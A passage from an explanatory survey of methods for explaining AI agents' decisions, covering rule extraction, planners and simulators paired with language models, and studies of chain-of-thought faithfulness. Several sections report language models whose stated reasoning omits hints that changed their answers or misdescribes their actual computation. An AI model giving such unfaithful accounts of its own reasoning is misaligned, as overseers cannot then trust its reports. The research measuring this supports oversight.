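6. It compares the rules' choices with the recorded ones, then lets the rules control the task.

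The language model does not write the explanation. When Terra and colleagues tried three models for this, the models left out some of the information and made errors in presenting the rest.

In Mountain Car, rules from the best version matched 94% of the agent's recorded actions and completed the task in some episodes. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the rules performed poorly because a few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin an episode. Another experiment used a simulated mobile phone network, where the agent tilted antennas.

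| Controller | Actions matched | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels per measurement | 80% | 0.505 |

The rules that imitated the agent more closely performed worse, so good performance does not prove that a text describes the agent accurately. Comparing the explanations with recorded actions is a better test, but it may overstate their accuracy here because the program wrote them from the same records.

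This check could also catch some errors in freely written summaries. A program could convert "the agent turns towards the nearest key" into a rule and count the exceptions. It could not do the same for "the agent checks for walls", since checking isn't an action, or for "to keep the parcel safe", which adds a motive without changing the road the robot takes.

### Training the explainer

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to write explanations that let a reader work out the agent's decision. The explainer receives the events leading up to the decision but not the decision, so it cannot simply repeat the answer. A second language model stands in for the reader and estimates how likely each decision is, given the events and the explanation. The explainer receives a reward when its explanation raises the estimated probability of the real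 decision.

Suppose the reader initially gives the ring road a probability of 0.5, and the sentence "The market is crowded" raises it to 0.8. That sentence scores 0.3. If the next sentence, "The clinic has a new colour", leaves the probability at 0.8, it scores 0.

Readers differ, and the second model may judge explanations differently from people, so Yang and colleagues train another network, called a rectified flow, to turn random numbers into a range of plausible estimates. They use the average of these, rather than the second model's own estimates, as the reward. They prove a limit on how far the new estimates can be from human judgements, provided that the second model's errors have the same statistical form as the random numbers.

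They tested the method on agents in StarCraft battles and on language models answering general-knowledge and mathematics questions. It outperformed other training methods by 1.9% to 18.2%. Performance fell by 6.9% to 12.4% when they used the second model's estimates directly. Human evaluators gave the method's explanations the highest scores for accuracy, logic and usefulness, and found them the least demanding to read.

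The training connects explanations to the agent's choices, because a persuasive argument for the wrong road receives little reward. But it does not reward true reasons more than false ones that support the same road. If "The robot avoids noise" raises the probability of the ring road from 0.8 to 0.9, that sentence receives a reward of 0.1, even if the robot has no microphone to detect noise.

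## Language models connected to a planner, an explainer or a simulator

A language model that has only a record of an agent's behaviour can only guess the agent's reasons. Another approach leaves the reasoning to a formal method, such as a planner, and uses the language model to interpret the question and word the reply. Suppose someone asks, "Would it take the robot much longer to stay out of the market?" The language model turns this into a request to forbid the market, the planner finds the 6-minute ring road, and the language model replies that staying out of the market adds 2 minutes. That number comes from the planner, so it will be correct as long as the language model forbade the right road and reported the result accurately.

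### From a typed question to a set of goals

Fouilhé and colleagues divide the work this way because they doubt that language models can plan reliably on their own. Their program explains why a plan cannot achieve all of a user's goals. It uses several copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini, each with its own instructions and worked examples.

A parent doesn't have time for both cooking dinner and the children's match. The current plan includes the match, and the parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

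1. The question translator classifies this as a "how" question and matches "cook dinner" to a goal on the program's list.
2. The interface shows the parent how the program understood the question.
3. A conventional algorithm calculates the correction sets, which are the smallest sets of goals to give up. They are {cooking} and {match}. Only {match} leaves cooking in place, so it is the answer.
4. The explanation translator puts the answer into words: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

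If the parent mentions a new goal, such as never taking the children shopping, a goal translator first writes it as a logical formula. The question translator itself answers questions about the program, such as "Which questions can I ask?" Follow-up questions go directly to the explanation translator, which is instructed to base every answer on the relevant conflicts and correction sets from the previous question.

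The language model has to do some of the reasoning to answer follow-up questions. One worked example in its instructions has five conflicts, and the user asks which would remain if the parent did not cook lunch. Two would remain, but no algorithm calculates this, so the language model has to go through the list and cross off the conflicts that involve lunch.

### Did the conversation help?

Fouilhé and colleagues recruited 131 people online and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Each of the 19 goals was worth a fixed number of points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Participants earned £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5 based on their score. One group typed questions to the language model or clicked on its suggestions. The other group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers generated from templates. Neither program had the goals' point values, so neither could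 recommend the best combination.

| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the best possible score | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The language-model group seemed to need fewer attempts to reach a good plan, but this difference was not significant either, and it disappeared when the researchers compared scores minute by minute. They suggest participants may have spent the time saved on longer conversations.

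Participants did prefer the language model. They rated it higher on average on every questionnaire item, and significantly higher on the two about how helpful the explanations were. Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that the design of menus and buttons may also have affected the results. They kept only participants who had used the explanations at least once. They applied this rule to both groups, which is fairer than the one-sided exclusions in the 2022 study of goal conflicts, but the groups could still differ if more people avoided the explanations in one interface than in the other.

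The language-model group asked half as many questions but obtained more information from the algorithm. A single typed question could cover all the unmet goals, as in "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?", whereas a template question covered only one. The group averaged 11.4 questions, which led to an average of 41.7 separate requests to the algorithm.

People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), while the template group showed no significant correlation (r = −0.16, p = 0.20). Participants chose how many questions to ask, so this does not show that asking helped. Those who most wanted the bonus may have asked more questions and also thought harder about their plans. The correlation was still significant for the number of questions per plan (r = 0.25, p = 0.04), so trying more plans does not fully explain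 it, but motivated people may also ask more about each plan. The contrast with the template group is hard to interpret because a high count there could mean that someone was checking goals one at a time. A better test would randomly assign people different limits on the number of questions.

The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen questions, and the program had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. Most of the errors were routing errors, in which the program asked for clarification it did not need, or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without a calculation.

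The translation accuracy may be lower for questions that people write themselves. Participants in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so another copy of the language model suggested up to three at a time. These suggestions made up 61.7% of the questions in the main study. If the sample had the same mix, participants wrote about 38 of its questions. If all nine errors were among those 38, the accuracy for them would be 76%.

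The study did not test the goal translator, which the researchers switched off so that everyone worked on the same task. It also did not measure whether the final replies described the conflicts correctly.

### Explaining a timetable with logic

*TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) applies the same division of labour to university timetables. The system plans a computer science degree over eight semesters and answers questions such as "Why course X instead of course Y?" It uses a logic-based method that Vasileiou and colleagues had developed earlier for explaining plans.

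The program writes the rules of the degree as logical clauses. Suppose students must take Introduction to Computer Science before Data Structures, and Data Structures before Analysis of Algorithms. A student asks why Analysis of Algorithms is not in semester 2. Let A₂ mean that it is in semester 2, and D₁ that Data Structures is in semester 1. Two clauses are relevant:

- ¬A₂ ∨ D₁, because Analysis of Algorithms can be in semester 2 only if Data Structures is in semester 1;
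- ¬D₁, because there is no earlier semester for the introductory course.

The two clauses together imply ¬A₂, but neither does alone, so the explanation consists of exactly these two. Each clause has a short English label, and GPT-4.1 combines the labels into a reply. GPT-4.1 also extracts the courses and semesters from the student's question, and the student confirms them before the program calculates anything.

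The method works only if the rules exclude the student's alternative. If both timetables satisfy every rule, there is no set of clauses to report.

Vasileiou and Yeoh compared the system with GPT-4.1 alone on 550 questions. GPT-4.1 received the timetable, the course descriptions, all the rules and some example answers.

| | TRACE-CS | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, questions about one course | 100% | 62.0% |
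| Correct, questions about six courses | 100% | 46.5% |
| Correct overall | 100% | 54.1% |
| Average length | 82 words | 159 words |
| Average time | 14.7 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Vasileiou and Yeoh judged the answers themselves and did not test the system on students. If they judged the final texts, as the word counts suggest, the perfect score is also evidence that a language model can put a few labelled rules into words without adding errors. The result for GPT-4.1 on its own is weaker evidence about current models, because they tested only one model with a simple prompt and expect that models trained for reasoning might narrow the gap.

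*Aurora* (2026) describes a course adviser in which a database query finds possible courses, a program in the logic language Prolog checks them, and a language model only words the result. The adviser's recommendations had an average similarity of 0.93 to experts' answers, compared with 0.68 for a language model alone. Its precision and recall for individual courses were between 0.81 and 0.83, while the language model alone scored close to zero because it often recommended courses that did not exist or that the student could not take. Text can resemble an expert's answer and still recommend the wrong courses, so similarity is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct.

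### Choosing a method for each question

Users may not know whether they need a counterfactual, a reward decomposition or another kind of explanation. *TalkToAgent* describes a system in which a language model, called the coordinator, reads each question and picks one of five methods. The researchers tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels.

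| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which measurement influenced the pumps most? | Score each input's contribution to the action |
| What is the agent trying to achieve in the long run? | Simulate the future and split the reward by kind and time |
| Why not set pump 1 to 2.5 volts? | Simulate that setting for a chosen period |
| Why not act more conservatively? | Smooth the agent's actions and simulate the result |
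| Why not use an on-off controller? | Write a new policy and simulate it |

For the fourth type of question, the program has to turn a word into a number. If bₜ is the action the agent originally took at time t, the alternative action is

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + α(bₜ − aₜ₋₁).

An α between 0 and 1 makes the behaviour more conservative, and an α above 1 makes it more aggressive. For example, if a pump is at 2 volts and the agent raises it to 6, the alternative with α = 0.3 raises it to 3.2 volts, then to 4.04, and so on.

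On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the intended method 97.5% of the time with examples in its prompt and 96.6% without. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also extracted all the times, settings and values of α correctly. However, the researchers wrote the questions to fit the five methods, and people who do not know the methods may ask questions that fit none of them, or several. Even in this test, most errors came from requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one method could handle.

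For the last type of question, one language model writes the code for the new policy and another compares the simulated behaviour with the request. If the code fails, a third suggests how to fix it. In one case, the user asked for pump 1 to be set to its maximum whenever the water in tank 1 fell below 0.2, and the comparison caught a policy that did not always do this. Without the third model's suggestions, the program often repeated the same error, needed more attempts and failed more often. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped users.

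### Choosing which simulations to run

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. Its method, AXIS, explains the actions of one vehicle among several. The language model chooses a series of simulations to find out what caused those actions, using four types of query.

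| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add | Adds a vehicle with a given start and destination |
| remove | Runs the scene again without a given vehicle |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle perform chosen manoeuvres from a given time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The procedure is a loop.

1. The program gives the language model the user's question and a description of what the vehicles have done so far.
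2. The language model chooses a query, or ends the loop if it needs no more information.
3. The simulator runs the query. If it changes the scene, the other vehicles react according to their own policies.
4. The program turns the result into text, including rewards such as the one for reaching the destination quickly.
5. The language model writes an interim explanation, and the loop returns to step 2.
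6. After at most ten rounds, the language model writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

In one example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. When the simulator removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the language model concludes that vehicle 0 was responding to vehicle 1. A "what" query shows that vehicle 1 was moving right, into vehicle 0's lane. Another shows that vehicle 2 was giving way, and the language model concludes that vehicle 2 had no influence. This may be true, but the evidence is weak because the language model never queried the simulator with vehicle 2 removed.

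In the conference version of the paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) base AXIS on a theory about which causes people mention. According to this theory, people favour a cause if, in similar situations, the event tends to happen when the cause is present and not when it is absent. For example, if a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the alcohol rather than the tree, because a drunk driver would probably have crashed even without the tree, and a sober one would not have crashed.

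AXIS needs a simulator that accurately predicts how other vehicles would react. The simulator's results show only what usually happens unless it also keeps the random events of the original episode, as structural causal models do.

### What the simulations added

The researchers tested AXIS on ten simulated traffic scenes with 22 questions. The vehicles used search algorithms to plan their routes, so the test did not include policies learned by neural networks. Five language models wrote explanations with and without the simulator, and a sixth, Claude 3.5, judged them. It gave each explanation two scores from 1 to 5. The preference score combined ratings such as completeness and trustworthiness, and the correctness score was based on a comparison with an expert's explanation. Claude 3.5 also used each explanation to pick the vehicle's goal from four options and its next action from another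 four. Each cell in the table gives the score without the simulator, then the score with it.

| Language model | Preference | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86, 2.50 | 3.00, 3.23 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69, 3.49 | 2.64, 3.18 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81, 2.36 | 3.14, 3.59 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.27, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19, 3.15 | 3.59, 4.23 | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.55 |
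| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33, 3.37 | 3.73, 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favoured AXIS. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and most models ran for about five rounds. Gyevnár and colleagues reported the explanation with the best combined score for preference and correctness, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would raise both scores even if the simulations were useless. A real user could not make the same selection, because it requires comparing each explanation with an expert's. The researchers also used three of the ten scenes to decide what information to include in the prompts, and then counted those scenes in the results.

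Goal and action accuracy are a fairer test because they did not affect the selection. Across all five models, the judge identified the goal in 57 of 110 cases without the simulator and 72 with it. It predicted the next action correctly in 58 and 63 cases respectively. With no explanation, it was right 56% of the time about the goal and 53% about the action, so explanations written without the simulator did not help. The simulations probably helped the judge recognise goals, but the evidence that they helped it predict actions is weak. The results for individual models are even less certain because the differences are so small. GPT-4.1's improvement from 0.59 to 0.73, for example, is a difference of three answers.

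The preference scores show a problem with using a language model as the judge. The scores fell for three of the five models, even though the researchers had selected explanations partly for high preference. The judge, Claude 3.5, often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, but the prompts had told the models not to include raw data, and people may not want it. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to compare the judge's scores with those of human participants.

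The choice of simulations also affected the results. DeepSeek-V3 used the "remove" and "whatif" queries less, which are the best ones for testing causes, and had the lowest correctness. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and based its explanation on that result alone. Models with up to 7 billion parameters could not use the method because they copied text from the prompt instead of writing queries.

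### Where errors can still enter

A correct calculation does not help if the language model mistranslates the question. Suppose a user asks for package 1 to arrive before package 2, and the model translates this as "package 2 does not arrive until package 1 has arrived". In the temporal logic that Fouilhé and colleagues use, this formula also requires package 1 to arrive eventually, so a plan that delivers neither package would violate it, even though the user might not object to that plan. Their interface can translate a formula back into English for the user to check, but few users would notice this difference. Similarly, someone who asks the pump agent to be more conservative may want a larger safety margin in the tanks, but the program will only make the pumps change more slowly.

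The language model may also select the wrong calculation or report only part of the result. When there are many conflicts, Fouilhé and colleagues let the language model summarise them or choose which to mention. If a reply mentions only one of several conflicts, it can be true, but the parent may still have no time to cook.

Finally, the language model's wording can change the meaning of a correct result. In an example from *TalkToAgent*, the calculation showed that the error in tank 2's water level contributed most to the setting of pump 1. The model's reply added that the agent was adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2. This is plausible, but the calculation only measures how strongly each input affects an action, so it doesn't establish the action's purpose.

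*Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* warns that language models tend to invent facts, avoid conflict and oversimplify. Avoiding conflict is a particular risk when the correct answer is that the user cannot have what they want. Fouilhé and colleagues tell their language models, among other things, to "Be nice, try to adapt to what the user wants", though they also require answers to follow from the calculated conflicts. If a parent insists that there must be time for both cooking and the match, an agreeable reply could contradict the algorithm's result.

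Fluent wording can also hide a mistake in the calculation. *TalkToAgent* reports that correcting an error in its program for scoring inputs slightly changed the scores and explanations but not its conclusions. A user who read only the original reply could not have noticed the error.

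## Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can also choose the actions itself. Suppose one controls the delivery robot, with a description of both roads in its prompt, and sends the robot through the market. When a user asks why it did not take the ring road, it replies, "The ring road would take 2 minutes longer." The user can confirm this from the task description, but the model may have chosen the market for another reason, such as the prompt listing it first.

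A planner answers the same question with a second plan, which a program checks against the task. Because the planner is designed to minimise time, comparing the two plans' times also shows why it chose the original. A language model's answer is more text from the same network, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that its choice depended on time.

### How well language models plan

Until about 2025, studies regularly concluded that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with models from 2026) shows that this is no longer true. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and gave them to language models in PDDL. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes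 no difference to an ordinary planner.

| Program | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A plan counted only if VAL, the checking program that Krarup and colleagues also use, accepted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 in another where the best planner solved 34. The language models also needed far more computing power.

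These results concern finding any valid plan, however long, for tasks without durations or numeric quantities. Ordinary planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan. Language models are also not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists. If the robot's model replies that no plan avoids the market, the user has no proof that this is true, whereas some planners can prove that a task has no solution.

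### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A language model can explain an answer it has already given, or it can write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, often in a separate thinking text. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates each word from the text so far, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

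*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second kind. Researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on stored patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as taught in school. That method is a correct way to add, but it was an incomplete account of what the network had done.

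Reasoning written before the answer can still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also describe models that calculate a wrong length for the side of a triangle, then use the right length a few lines later without mentioning the correction. The written steps would not have led to the answer, so the model must have done some of the computation without writing it down. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier research suggests that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

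One way to test whether the reasoning affects the model's output is to alter it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into a chain of thought and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. If an engineer changed the travel time for the market road in the robot's reasoning from 4 minutes to 7, and the model still chose that road as the faster one, its choice could not have depended on that line.

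### Adding a hint and looking for it in the explanation

A more common test is to change something in the input that should not matter, find the cases where this changes the model's answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues, whose study Barez and colleagues summarise, reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the position and instead gave reasons for whichever answer they chose.

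Reasoning models do better, but how much better depends on the test. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models, asking each one 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score.

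Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
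| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion ranks second from last in one column and first in the other. The two methods treat a response such as "The professor says C, but let me work it out" differently, because it mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason. By the first method, individual models scored from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Such a percentage therefore depends on the model, hint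 and scoring method together, and is a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning is faithful in ordinary use.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the models may simply have given short answers that left out most of their reasoning, including the hint, because his prompts told them to select one answer and, as he describes them, did not ask for an explanation.

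*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions the hint test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to consider an argument that then determines its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it a risk. They also found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on these chains as accounts of how a model works.

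### Predicting the model's other answers

The second main test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this measure and found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it helped people predict the model's answers. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make them more informative.

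Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Each model gave two kinds of explanation, a chain of thought and one written after the answer. They then used seven sets of altered questions. Each model wrote one set. The other four were made by reversing an assumption, replacing a word with a related one, changing a word such as "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact.

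Two language models acted as readers and predicted the answers to the altered questions, with and without the explanation. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made little difference.

Most of this gain is less impressive, because it comes from the researchers' decision to count declining to guess as a wrong prediction. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for one of the seven sets, using GPT-4's chains of thought.

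| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 77% | 92% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66% | 81% |
| Correct, out of its guesses | 86% | 88% |

GPT-4.1's guesses became only 2.6 percentage points more accurate on average across all seven sets and both kinds of explanation from GPT-4. The explanations may still have helped, since the extra questions GPT-4.1 attempted were probably harder. But a reader who had to guess every time would have gained less than the headline figures suggest.

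The results for people support this. Hong and Roth asked 28 students to make the same predictions about GPT-4, first without the explanations and then with them, and the students had to choose yes or no every time. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That gain could easily be due to chance, or to practice from the first round. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, the kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy that Gyevnar and Towers warn about. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

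Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no decisions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case that differed in at most two features, for 7,000 pairs of cases in all. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

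(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.2 = 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. The readers had to guess every time, so the gain cannot come from extra attempts. The average score was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars (6.0%).

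In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The original explanations were consistently more useful, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. The advantage was small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so other models' explanations provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. This share was even larger for the other four families. Much of the benefit of a self-explanation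 may therefore come from a sensible account of why anyone would make that decision.

The readers in this study were also all language models. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the language models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the scores may not carry over to human readers.

### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

A user can also ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. They obtained each model's decision for every possible combination of features, 1,600 to 1,936 per task. They could then find the smallest change that would alter a decision and compare it with the counterfactual the model gave.

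When asked only for a change that would alter the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was much larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 answered in 46% of cases with the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little to alter the decision. In the income task, the share of answers that altered it fell from 97% to 36% on average. Even with this request, the models found the exact smallest change in only 15% of cases across the three tasks.

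For the delivery robot, the first kind of answer would be "I would take the market if it were empty" and the second "I would take it if the risk were 9% instead of 10%." If the robot actually takes the market only when the risk is below 6.7%, the first answer is correct but tells the user little, and the second is false. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' decisions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A program can test a model's counterfactual by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

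### Carrying the other methods over

These experiments all tested single decisions, but an agent chooses a sequence of actions. It is unclear how much anyone has tested contrastive questions, replanning or policy summaries on agents that run on language models. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), earlier work had prompted language models to contrast right and wrong answers, but had not examined whether they infer the same foil as people when a question leaves it out.

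Replanning would need few changes if the task is in PDDL, since either the language model or an ordinary planner could supply the hypothetical plan. Comparing the two plans would show whether the market was the better road, but not whether the model chose it for that reason. To test this, an engineer could raise the travel time through the market to 7 minutes. If the model chose the market because it was faster, it should switch to the ring road.

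Policy summaries would need a new way to choose which moments to show. HIGHLIGHTS relies on Q-values, which a language model does not normally produce. A program could instead run the model many times in the same situation and measure how much its choices vary, which is similar to the entropy measure of Huang and colleagues. However, the choices may vary for reasons unrelated to their importance, such as an ambiguous prompt.

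Tests of prediction would also need adapting. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that an explanation of a news summary may let a reader predict what the next summary will cover, but not its exact words. Many plans may also fit the same explanation, so it would be fairer to ask a reader to predict whether the next plan uses the market than to predict every action in it.
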